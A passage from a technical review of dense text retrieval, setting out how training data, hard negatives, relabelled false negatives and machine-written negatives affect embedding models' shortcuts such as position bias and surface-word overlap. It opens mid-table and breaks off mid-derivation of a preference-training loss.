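|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | +0.014 | −0.051 | −0.057 |
| Natural Questions | +0.020 | −0.081 | −0.085 |
| HotpotQA | +0.003 | +0.017 | −0.021 |
| FiQA (finance) | −0.055 | −0.227 | −0.238 |
| Touché 2020 | −0.077 | −0.202 | −0.193 |
| SCIDOCS | +0.010 | −0.051 | −0.035 |
| TREC-COVID | −0.182 | −0.252 | −0.285 |
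| Average of all 14 | −0.023 | −0.097 | −0.109 |

Adding a hard negative shifted the preference towards machine text on 13 of the 14 collections, all except HotpotQA. Using only hard negatives instead of in-batch ones shifted it that way on all 14. Hard negatives also differ from in-batch ones in difficulty and in how often they are mislabelled, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude such influences. Avoiding hard negatives also has a drawback, because the model trained only with in-batch negatives was less accurate.

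The experiment shows that changing the negatives can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another. A hard negative that repeats the query's words makes shared words less useful for identifying the relevant document, but if that negative is also badly written, it makes fluency more useful.

It is less clear which property the models learned. Perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in retrieval scores, with correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-passage pairs. In the embeddings, machine-written versions of passages differ from human-written ones in a consistent direction, which partly matches the direction from irrelevant to relevant MS MARCO passages. Removing this direction from the passage vectors of five retrievers, without retraining, reduced their average preference for machine text by 33% to 90%, so a single vector can evidently support a less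 biased ranking.

### Moving the evidence within the training documents

Position bias allows a cleaner test of the data explanation than the four failures do, because researchers can choose where the evidence sits in every training document. For such a test in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o mini write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended part clearly above the other two.

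They then assembled four training sets of about 41,000 examples each. The evidence was always at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth set contained equal numbers of each kind. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, which gave 32 retrievers.

Every model did best when the evidence was in the same position as in its training data. When the answer to a SQuAD question was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG at 10 of 0.67 after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on ends. When the answer came after the 500th character, the scores were 0.41 and 0.70. The models encode word order in different ways, and before fine-tuning some slightly favoured the beginning and others the end, but training overrode these tendencies. The researchers also compared four ways of pooling the token vectors in one model, and the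 direction of the bias matched the training data each time.

Positional sensitivity here is 1 minus the ratio of a model's lowest score to its highest across positions. On SQuAD, balanced training cut this sensitivity by 57% to 87% compared with training the same model on whichever one-sided set made it most biased. Compared with beginning-only training, the reduction was 52% to 86%. This second comparison matters more in practice because relevant text in MS MARCO also tends to come early.

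All 32 retrievers used a single vector, so a single vector does not by itself cause a strong position bias. The bias also survives because of the benchmark data. A developer who picked a model by its average score on three standard benchmarks would pick a biased one. The models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345, mainly because two of the benchmarks have most of their evidence near the start.

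### How many combinations can one vector length support?

The strongest argument for blaming the vector comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Their dataset LIMIT consists of invented profiles that list what people like, with queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" A relevance matrix shows which documents each query should return. With four people and two correct answers per query, it has at most six different rows:

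| Who likes … | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bridges? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| candles? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| drums? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| eels? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| figs? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vectors of two numbers always exclude two of the six pairs, as in the earlier example of four documents on a circle. Vectors of three numbers allow all six, because the profiles can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a query that points halfway between any two corners is closest to those two.

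Weller and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose that some query must be able to return each possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, and that the documents in the set must outscore all others by at least 2γ. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, because a smaller change could not reverse the order of two documents by that margin. Only a limited number of points this far apart fit into a space of *d* dimensions, so

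$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

With γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 425 numbers each to return every set of 100 documents from a million. To return every set of 1,000 from a billion, they need at least 6,177, more than the 4,096 in the largest embeddings researchers commonly use. But nearly all of these sets are arbitrary mixtures that nobody would search for, so a real search engine can use embeddings with far fewer numbers.

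Each of LIMIT's 1,000 queries has a different pair of profiles as its correct answer, out of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 profiles. The full test mixes these 46 with almost 50,000 others. On it, the best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in the top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. With only the 46 profiles to choose from, no embedding model placed 60% of the correct ones in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the profiles and queries together, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

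Here the retrievers gave too little weight to an exact word, as they did with "legionella", whereas the first failure in the jina-embeddings-v3 report came from giving exact words too much weight. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's by 39%.

Weller and colleagues fine-tuned one model on similar data with different likes to test whether the models failed because such texts were unfamiliar. Its recall at 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. Training on the test queries themselves worked, so the model could memorise the answers but not learn the task. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar data did not cause the failures.

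### Why embeddings fail on LIMIT

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, show that vectors of only five numbers can represent all of LIMIT. Number the profiles, and suppose the correct ones for a query are 2 and 5. The function

$$f(j)=-(j-1.5)(j-2.5)(j-4.5)(j-5.5)$$

is positive for profiles 2 and 5 and negative for every other whole number. Multiplied out, it has five coefficients. If these form the query's vector and profile *j* has the vector (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴), their dot product is *f*(*j*), and the two correct profiles rank first.

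No real index could use these vectors. Profile 50,000 would contain a number above 10¹⁸, and the score differences would be tiny relative to the vectors' lengths, which is why Weller and colleagues require a margin. Still, both groups agree that LIMIT needs few numbers per vector. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text, 12 numbers were enough for the 46 profiles, and current models have at least several hundred.

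S and colleagues also saw a much larger gain from training. They divided LIMIT's queries into a training set and a test set and fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which raised recall at 10 on the test queries from 1.2% to 39.7%. Some of this gain probably comes from a shortcut, because only 46 profiles are ever relevant and the model can learn which ones from the training queries. Picking ten of those 46 at random would give a recall at 10 of 22%. Returning all 46 would give a recall at 50 of 100%, which is exactly what the fine-tuned model scored.

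Another version learned from queries that name two likes. Its recall on LIMIT reached 57% at 10 and 86% at 50, so it had not just memorised the 46 profiles. A single vector can therefore learn part of the task, but this version's recall at 100 on MS MARCO fell from 63% to 23%. A late-interaction model fine-tuned on LIMIT solved the task almost perfectly and lost only one point on MS MARCO.

S and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to crowding, in which some irrelevant documents outscore the right one by chance as the collection grows. In a simplified calculation where each of a profile's 48 likes has its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, the profile's vector would have a cosine of about 1/√48 = 0.14 with each like. Irrelevant profiles would score around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d* for vectors of *d* numbers. With 256 numbers, about 500 of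 50,000 irrelevant profiles would score above 0.14 by chance. With 1,024 numbers, the expected count is about 0.1.

Vectors of the usual length would therefore do well if they were ideally spread out, but real ones are not. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's vectors for "feta cheese" and "wrestling" had a cosine similarity of 0.48. Training could in principle separate them, but S and colleagues observed erratic changes in the single-vector model. In the late-interaction model, all the pairs of likes they tracked moved clearly apart.

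### A good query vector may exist without training finding it

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how well a retriever could do if its document vectors stayed fixed but its query vectors were as good as possible. For each query, they used the correct answers to search for the vector that ranked those answers highest. Recall reached at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, even with document vectors from the small model DistilBERT. With the query vectors that models actually produced, recall rarely exceeded 50%.

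Fine-tuning helped mainly on queries the models had already seen. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98% on its training queries and 25% on new ones. On new LIMIT queries, it reached 6.8%, slightly above the 4.3% expected from guessing among the 46 profiles, while a late-interaction model reached 99.8%.

These results make it unlikely that failures on ordinary benchmarks come from vectors having too few numbers. They do not show that document vectors preserve the details needed to match a question. If all vectors have the same length, a query vector identical to a document's vector always ranks that document first, regardless of what the vector represents. The 95% figure therefore shows that documents can be told apart, but not that a model could work out from the question which one to choose.

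Wikum and colleagues show that training can fail even when the labels are correct and the vectors are long enough. They construct a task that a small network could solve perfectly, but for which a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. It is unknown whether ordinary search involves tasks like this.

A single vector is the weaker design for some tasks, as *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) prove mathematically. But *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* points out that Weller and colleagues' theory does not imply that LIMIT needs long vectors.

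### Keeping the data and changing the architecture

If the single vector caused position bias, the bias should shrink in late-interaction models and disappear in rerankers. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* allows this comparison. Besides SQuAD, it uses 13,902 educational web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end of each. The table shows nDCG at 10 on these web passages.

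| System | Type | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| BGE-M3, single-vector mode | Single vector | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Single vector | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BGE-M3, late-interaction mode | Late interaction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ColBERTv2 | Late interaction | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| BGE reranker (v2-m3) | Reranker | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

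The two modes of BGE-M3 are the best comparison because they share a base model and training configuration. The score fell by 8 points from beginning to end in single-vector mode and by 5 in late-interaction mode. On SQuAD, it fell by 10 and 4 points. Compressing a passage into one vector therefore seems to worsen the bias. The researchers tested late interaction on a smaller sample of the questions, but this is unlikely to explain a difference that appears on both datasets.

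The other systems do not fit the single-vector explanation. NV-Embed-v2 produces a single vector and shows no decline here, while ColBERTv2 keeps every token vector and declines the most. Some of ColBERTv2's decline may be due to input length. It is based on BERT, which reads at most 512 tokens, so it may not have processed the end of many passages.

The reranker's stable scores seem to favour the vector explanation, since it reads the query and passage together. But *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) found that three kinds of reranker learned a position bias from skewed relevance labels. A model that reads both texts together can find evidence anywhere in the passage, but it may not learn to do so. Together with the experiment that moved the evidence, this suggests that the training data determine which position a model favours, and that the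 architecture affects how much accuracy it loses when the evidence is elsewhere.

### Which cause fits which failure?

None of these experiments tested all four failures, so assigning causes to them also depends on the evidence from earlier sections.

| Failure | Evidence for the data | Evidence for the vector | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface overlap | A search engine chose MS MARCO's relevant passages, and rerankers also make the error | Some language models that read both texts recover disguised mathematical problems | Mainly the data |
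| Confused names | Training on birthplaces greatly improved answers about unseen people | Token vectors contain details that the final vector lacks | Both |
| Yes-or-no questions | Training on negation examples improves scores on that test | Models that read both texts handle negation best | Unclear |
| Low-quality documents | Relevance labels can create a preference for a style | Little text in a short document dilutes a matching title | The data for style, probably pooling for short texts |

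The evidence that the failures come from the training data is strongest for surface overlap. The rerankers that chose misleading passages on DRUID did not use a fixed document vector, and many retrievers learn from examples selected partly by a search engine that favours shared words. This evidence is still indirect. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on labels found through word matching and once on labels found by hand, and compare how often each version chooses a passage with misleading overlap.

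Retraining improved results on names enough to rule out a hard limit on what one vector can represent. But training on one kind of question helped little with others, much as fine-tuned models in Wikum and colleagues' study failed on new queries. Taghavi and colleagues interpret hard-to-find names as examples of the limits of embedding spaces, but they could predict these names from the vectors, which shows that the limits follow a pattern. Another difficulty is the granularity dilemma, in which a vector that gives more weight to every name can give too little to the one that matters.

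The multi-vector model ColBERTv2 did worse than the best single-vector models on NevIR, which tests negation, so the number of vectors is not the only difference between architectures that matters. Rerankers did better, possibly because they can interpret a passage using the question, whereas ColBERTv2 computes its document vectors in advance. However, NevIR covers only statements and their denials, not the effect of yes-or-no wording.

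The preference for low-quality documents probably has more than one cause. The experiments with different negatives suggest that labels can teach a model to favour polished text. Labels cannot explain the high rank of "Pass", but the lack of other text to dilute its matching title can. To separate the two causes, researchers could train a single-vector and a late-interaction version of one model on the same data and compare how each ranks a matching title with and without an argument below it.

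## Does training on hard negatives remove the shortcuts?

If a model learns a shortcut because some cue separates relevant passages from random ones, the obvious fix is to train it on irrelevant passages that also have the cue. Suppose that 80% of relevant passages share a query's main words, compared with 1% of random passages and 95% of the passages that BM25 ranks highest. The formula from Huang and colleagues then gives the score advantage a passage would get for sharing those words if an ideal model could use only this cue.

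| Negatives | Calculation | Advantage of shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | ln(0.80/0.01) − ln(0.20/0.99) | +5.98 |
| Half random, half BM25 | ln(0.80/0.48) − ln(0.20/0.52) | +1.47 |
| BM25 only | ln(0.80/0.95) − ln(0.20/0.05) | −1.56 |

Hard negatives can weaken a shortcut, but too many of one kind can reverse it, so that the model avoids passages that share words with the query. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR with BM25 negatives as well as in-batch ones, which may be one reason DPR misses exact matches.

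### Where hard negatives come from

BM25 takes the least compute of any source of hard negatives. According to *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025), developers run it once and keep the same negatives throughout training, but these negatives are biased towards exact word matches.

Hard negatives can also come from the retriever itself. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes a common procedure: train a retriever, collect the wrong passages it ranks highest, discard the retriever, train a new one with those passages as negatives, and repeat until accuracy stops improving. The ANCE method instead refreshes the negatives during training.

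A third option is to search the collection with a stronger embedding model, called the teacher. *NV-Embed* (2024) used E5-mistral-7b-instruct as its teacher. Finally, a language model can write negatives to given specifications. The table gives invented examples for the question "Where was Sofia Albert born?"

| Source | Possible negative | Cue it makes less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | "Albert Stone was born in Leeds." | Shared words and partial names |
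| The retriever in training | The life of another actress with a similar career | Whatever the retriever currently overrates |
| A stronger teacher | A page on Sofia Albert's films | Closeness of topic |
| A language model | "Sofia Albert died in Lyon." | Any detail the developer chooses |

The first three sources can only find passages that exist in the collection. Even when a misleading passage is in the collection, a teacher that doesn't share the student's shortcut ranks it low and may never supply it.

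### What random and hard negatives optimise

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, argue that the two kinds of negative give training different goals. They count one pairwise error for each irrelevant document that ranks above a relevant one. Let *E*_q be the number of errors for query *q*, with one relevant document per query. Random negatives minimise the total, while the model's own top *K* wrong documents minimise a total in which no query counts for more than *K*:

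$$\text{random: }\min_\theta\sum_q E_q(\theta)\qquad\qquad\text{hard: }\min_\theta\sum_q\min\big(E_q(\theta),K\big)$$

Two hypothetical models each rank documents for ten queries, with *K* = 200. For nine of the queries, model A ranks the relevant document sixth and model B ranks it first. On the tenth, model A makes 10,000 errors and model B makes 20,000.

| Model | All errors | Errors, at most 200 per query | Mean reciprocal rank |
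|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,045 | 245 | 0.15 |
| B | 20,000 | 200 | 0.90 |

Random negatives favour model A and hard negatives favour model B, which almost anyone would rather use. Errors on real data can be just as concentrated in a few queries. When Zhan and colleagues trained a model on random negatives, 0.2% of MS MARCO's development queries accounted for 60% of all its errors.

They then compared several training methods on those queries. The table gives average errors per query, followed by two standard measures.

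| Negatives | All errors | Errors, at most 200 | Reciprocal rank at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 659 | 39.3 | 0.301 | 0.853 |
| BM25, fixed | 2,432 | 46.4 | 0.309 | 0.813 |
| The model's own, refreshed every 10,000 steps (ANCE) | 1,448 | 37.3 | 0.338 | 0.862 |
| An earlier retriever's, fixed, plus random (STAR) | 1,128 | 35.8 | 0.340 | 0.867 |
| STAR, then the current top results at every step (ADORE) | 1,037 | 34.4 | 0.347 | 0.876 |

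The last three rows fit the theory, with more errors overall than the random method but fewer near the top. Fixed BM25 negatives do not, because they led to more errors both overall and near the top. BM25's top results differ from the dense retriever's, and the retriever soon learns to rank BM25's results low. The loss can then approach zero while other irrelevant documents rank at the top. BM25 negatives can therefore teach a model not to rely on shared words, but they provide no information about the cue it adopts next.

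ADORE avoids the problem by searching the collection again at every training step. To make this practical, it freezes the document vectors and trains only the query encoder, so it cannot restore details those vectors have lost. In the birthplace experiment by Sciavolino and colleagues, most of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder, which ADORE keeps fixed.

Hard negatives also work poorly without easy ones. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) reports that models trained only on hard negatives could not outperform models trained on random ones. Developers still mix the two. For example, in *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them*, Takehi, Clavié and colleagues (2025) combined a teacher model's negatives with 35% from BM25 and 30% chosen at random. They warn that a model trained only on near-relevant negatives may fail to learn broad distinctions.

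### When the negative is a right answer

Hard negatives are chosen because they look relevant to the query, and some of them actually are relevant. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* notes that hard negatives are especially likely to be false negatives, because they come from the top of a ranking and annotators have labelled only a few passages per query.

False negatives may strengthen a shortcut. Because MS MARCO's annotators chose only from Bing's top results, a passage that answers the query in unexpected words may be unlabelled and used as a negative. Training then teaches the model to give a low score to a correct answer that shares few words with the query.

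A common filter compares each candidate with the labelled passage and keeps it only if

$$s(q,d^-)<0.95\cdot s(q,d^+)$$

If the teacher gives the relevant passage a score of 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so the rule removes a candidate that scores 0.78 and keeps one that scores 0.74. *NV-Embed* used this rule, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) still uses it for models that search images of document pages.

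The filter removes every candidate that scores above the limit, including irrelevant ones that the teacher scores too highly. In the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, most retrievers scored the foil above the evidence more than 97% of the time. If one of them were the teacher, the filter would discard nearly all the foils, which are the negatives that would best expose the teacher's shortcuts. *Piccolo2* (2024) takes negatives from ranks 50 to 100 because higher-ranked ones usually lowered performance, and this has the same drawback.

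Methods that read the query and passage together can in principle keep a misleading passage as a negative and remove a relevant one. RocketQA, an earlier training method, keeps only candidates that a reranker confidently judges irrelevant. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), earlier work found that relevance judgements from a language model reduced false negatives more than score thresholds did. But Hagström and colleagues showed that rerankers can also be misled by surface overlap, so their errors may end up in the filtered data.

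### Relabelling the negatives

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (also published as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*), Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much such errors matter. They started with 15 retrieval datasets from the training collection for the BGE models, about 1.6 million examples in all. They left out one dataset at a time and fine-tuned E5 (base), a 110-million-parameter model, on the rest.

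Removing some of the training data improved the model's score. Dropping ELI5, a set of forum questions that call for long answers, raised the average nDCG at 10 on 14 datasets from the BEIR benchmark from 0.519 to 0.525. The researchers then kept only MS MARCO, HotpotQA, NQ, FEVER, SciDocsRR, FiQA and ArguAna, a total of 680,000 examples, and the model scored 0.529. However, they chose these seven datasets partly by their effect on BEIR, so some of this gain may come from fitting the training data to the test.

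Next, they looked for false negatives in every dataset except ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments. GPT-4o mini read each query with its relevant passages and up to 25 hard negatives, and flagged any negative that seemed relevant. GPT-4o, which was more expensive and more reliable, then checked the flagged examples.

GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative in 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO examples. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 56%. The share was 33% for NQ and 3% for SciDocsRR. More than half of the affected examples had just one. The researchers dropped examples with more than seven false negatives, because so many right answers suggest an ambiguous query.

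They compared three repairs: deleting the whole example, deleting only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as relevant. The table shows nDCG at 10 for the last two. AIR-Bench is a test set generated by language models. "Unseen" datasets are those with no examples in the training data.

| Model and test | Original labels | False negatives deleted | False negatives relabelled |
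|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base), 16 BEIR datasets | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| E5 (base), 7 unseen BEIR datasets | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.445 |
| E5 (base), AIR-Bench | 0.368 | 0.374 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 BEIR datasets | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen BEIR datasets | 0.441 | 0.433 | 0.454 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.365 |
| Qwen2.5-3B reranker, 16 BEIR datasets | 0.575 | Not reported | 0.583 |
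| Qwen2.5-3B reranker, 7 unseen BEIR datasets | 0.479 | Not reported | 0.497 |

Relabelling false negatives as positives helped in every row, with the largest gains on unseen datasets. Deleting the false negatives helped E5 a little and did not help Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on additional relevant passages, rather than from no longer penalising the model for scoring them highly. Deleting whole training examples lowered E5's BEIR average slightly, to 0.506.

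The new labels are far from perfect. Three people judged 670 query-passage pairs, and their agreement with GPT-4o was modest (a Cohen's κ of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o mini). For a query about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o marked a passage about *Food & Wine* as relevant, although that magazine is not one of the choices. A label like this trains a model to treat a similar topic as enough for relevance, which is the shortcut suspected in yes-or-no questions.

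Thakur and colleagues also tested whether existing rerankers could have found the same false negatives. For each query, they took as many of the reranker's top-ranked negatives as GPT-4o had flagged and counted how many were the same. The best reranker matched 88% of GPT-4o's selections on SciDocsRR, 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA. The researchers suspect that training on mislabelled data has made the rerankers worse at spotting wrong labels.

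None of these tests isolates a shortcut. Touché 2020 comes closest, because short texts with matching titles had ranked too high there. Relabelling raised E5's score on it from 0.256 to 0.266 and the reranker's from 0.275 to 0.313. The gains could come from fewer short texts near the top or from better ranking of ordinary arguments, and Touché's incomplete labels make either change hard to detect.

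### Negatives that a language model writes

Written negatives avoid the main limit of mining because a developer can ask for any error, but they add a new difference between relevant and irrelevant text. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 queries per dataset. They varied only the negatives and, in the last row of the table, the loss. The table gives nDCG at 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. mMARCO is a Chinese translation of MS MARCO.

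| Negatives per query | mMARCO | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| 15 from BM25 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Machine-written only, simple prompt | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Machine-written only, step-by-step prompt | 34.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| 15 from BM25, 3 from the simple prompt | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
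| 15 from BM25, 3 from the step-by-step prompt, adjusted loss | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 | 66.6 |

Training on BM25 negatives beat training on random ones on all four datasets, but only by 1.8 points on average. Average recall at 10 was lower with BM25 negatives (71.7 compared with 72.7), which fits the argument that hard negatives improve the top of a ranking but make it somewhat worse further down.

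When every relevant passage comes from the collection and a language model wrote every negative, a retriever can minimise the training loss by recognising machine-written text. This doesn't help at test time, when all the candidates come from the collection, so the scores are near zero.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the same thing happens when the negatives are mixed. Early in training, a machine-written negative contributed about 1.3 times as much to the loss as a BM25 negative. By the end, it contributed less than a hundredth as much. That alone shows only that such negatives were easy for the model. But when an embedding model that had not trained on these texts encoded them, 24% formed clusters separate from all other text. Many were vague or off topic. A retriever that relies on this difference would rank machine-written pages lower, whereas training on ordinary mined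 negatives can have the opposite effect.

Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model lists what a passage must contain to answer the query and writes negatives that each fail one requirement, for example by describing events of 2017 when the query asks about 2019. It imitates the style of sample passages from the collection. Second, an additional loss spreads the written negatives across the range of similarity scores and keeps their total weight near their share of all negatives, here 3 out of 18. This makes it harder to tell from a passage's score whether a language model wrote it.

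On TriviaQA, BM25 alone scored 56.8. The better negatives without the extra loss scored 57.6, the extra loss with the simpler negatives scored 57.1, and the better negatives with the extra loss scored 59.0. Both the better negatives and the extra loss seem to matter, but the researchers did not directly test whether the retriever still distinguishes human from machine text.

Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, found a smaller drop in ranking quality when the small model DistilBERT was trained on machine-written negatives. Its average nDCG at 10 across ten BEIR datasets was 0.359 with BM25 negatives, 0.366 with negatives mined by a stronger model, and 0.292 with the combined output of four language models. Training also used in-batch negatives from the collection, so the model could not minimise its loss just by treating machine-written text as irrelevant. This may be why the scores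 did not collapse.

Another explanation for the deficit, from Sinha, is that the generated texts were so similar to the relevant passages that some may have been false negatives. A prompt for "almost relevant" text can fail by producing either a right answer or something too vague to be useful.

Other researchers report gains from written negatives. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) found that negatives from a top-tier language model helped substantially, particularly with smaller retrievers. *Negative Matters* describes a method that generates negatives at several levels of similarity and moves from easy to hard ones during training, with leading results on a general embedding benchmark. Written negatives can therefore help, but a developer has to check whether they differ from relevant text in ways other than relevance.

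### A higher average can hide a stronger shortcut

Most of these studies evaluate their negatives by average retrieval accuracy, which is barely affected by a shortcut that misleads the model on only a few queries. If shared wording points to the wrong passage for 5% of queries, a model that is right on 60% of the ordinary queries and 10% of the misleading ones averages 57.5%. A second model that is right on 64% of the ordinary queries and 5% of the misleading ones averages 61.1%. The second model scores higher overall even though it gets only half as many of the misleading queries right.

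A lower benchmark average can also be misleading. For example, balancing the position of the evidence in training reduced position bias but lowered the average. To find out whether hard negatives remove a shortcut, researchers need to measure both how much the model relies on the shortcut and how well it retrieves in general.

In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) used near-misses as hard negatives in training. A near-miss keeps most of another sentence's words but changes its meaning. Theirs add or remove a negation, change who does what to whom ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"), or reverse a spatial relation. In a similar example from Jina AI, a woman has dinner before seeing a film in one sentence and after seeing it in the other, yet jina-embeddings-v3 gives the pair a cosine similarity of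 0.9833.

Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned four embedding models on 100,000 examples from NQ. They then trained a second version of each on a mixture in which 19% of the examples contained near-misses. The table shows average nDCG at 10 on NanoBEIR, a small version of BEIR that neither set of models was trained for.

| Model | NQ only | With near-misses | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
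| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The 40% loss occurred in only one model, and the other three lost 8% to 9%. The reason for this difference is unclear. Each model trained for only about four minutes, so the large drop may have come from settings that didn't suit this model, although it appeared with three random seeds.

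The training made the model somewhat more sensitive to these differences. On held-out pairs, the similarity score between a sentence and its near-miss fell clearly for negations and spatial reversals. The average score also fell for changes in who does what, but the scores still overlapped with those of other kinds of pair.

The researchers attribute the trade-off to representing each text as a single vector. If a sentence's vector is close to the sum of its word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have almost the same vector, because word order doesn't affect the sum. Separating them means moving away from the arrangement that keeps texts on the same topic close together. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem behind it is informal and assumes that word vectors add up in this way, which is only partly true of contextual models.

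The design of the examples may be another cause. In each near-miss example, the query and the relevant text were the same sentence, and the negative was an altered version of it. A sentence always has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so the model could improve only by lowering the score of the altered text. The examples included no rewordings that preserved the meaning, so a model could do well on them by lowering similarity after any edit. That would hurt it whenever a passage answers a question in different words. Training on near-misses may therefore have increased the reliance on wording that it should have reduced. Training with a paraphrase as the relevant text would show how much of the harm comes from this design.

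Further training can harm retrieval even without near-misses. *When Fine-Tuning Fails* (2025) reports that fine-tuning consistently lowered the retrieval accuracy of the same MiniLM-L6 model, which had already learned from more than a billion sentence pairs. The version of each model trained without near-misses may therefore be worse than the original model. This doesn't explain the losses in the table, because both versions of each model had further training.

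When Ralev and colleagues reranked the top 100 results with MaxSim, a late-interaction method, ordinary retrieval improved, but near-misses still scored almost as high as exact matches. MaxSim takes the best match for each token wherever it occurs, so changing the word order has little effect on the score. A small transformer given the whole grid of token similarities rejected near-misses much better, especially when the researchers trained it together with the encoder.

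### What makes a hard negative work

Hard negatives correct a shortcut if the cue no longer separates relevant from irrelevant passages and no easier difference replaces it. The experiment on position bias came close to meeting both conditions, since its training sets differed mainly in where the evidence was. Machine-written negatives introduce an easier difference unless the developer hides their origin, and negatives from a poorly written part of the collection can introduce one too.

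BM25 negatives meet the first condition for surface overlap and partly matching names, with little computation. They work best when mixed with random negatives and newer ones from the retriever itself. Their effect on average accuracy is well documented, but the studies here did not count how often the trained retrievers still choose a passage with misleading overlap. Teaching a model to notice names also faces the granularity dilemma, because a negative that differs in one name does not show which name matters most in a query.

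Mining is less promising for yes-or-no questions because a collection may contain few passages that merely repeat the question or reverse one fact. A developer may have to write them. For low-quality documents, a text such as "Pass" under a matching title would be a good hard negative, but if the teacher scored it too highly, it would exceed the 95% limit and be excluded from the training set.

The loss in general accuracy depends partly on when training stops. Van den Elsen and colleagues used both NevIR and MS MARCO to choose the stopping point, and kept almost all of a single-vector model's gain on negation while avoiding part of its loss in ordinary retrieval.

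## Does training on preference data and synthetic counterexamples correct the four failures?

Hard negatives have to be irrelevant, so they are poorly suited to correcting for low-quality documents, many of which are relevant. Suppose one page about descaling a kettle says only to use vinegar, while another explains how much to use, how long to wait and how to rinse. Annotators labelling relevance can mark both pages as relevant, and those labels don't train a retriever to rank either one higher. If asked which page they prefer, they would pick the second. Preference judgements can therefore order documents that share a relevance label, and raters can base them on clarity or completeness as well as relevance.

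When Sturua and colleagues trained jina-embeddings-v3, they used preference data of this kind to address the failure with low-quality documents. They used synthetic counterexamples, which are machine-written hard negatives that each reproduce a particular mistake, to address the other three failures.

### One loss with two names

Preference training needs a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a rater would choose one text over the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If texts *a* and *b* have rewards *r*ₐ and *r*_b, then

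$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices that raters actually made. Now take the contrastive loss with a single negative and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the top:

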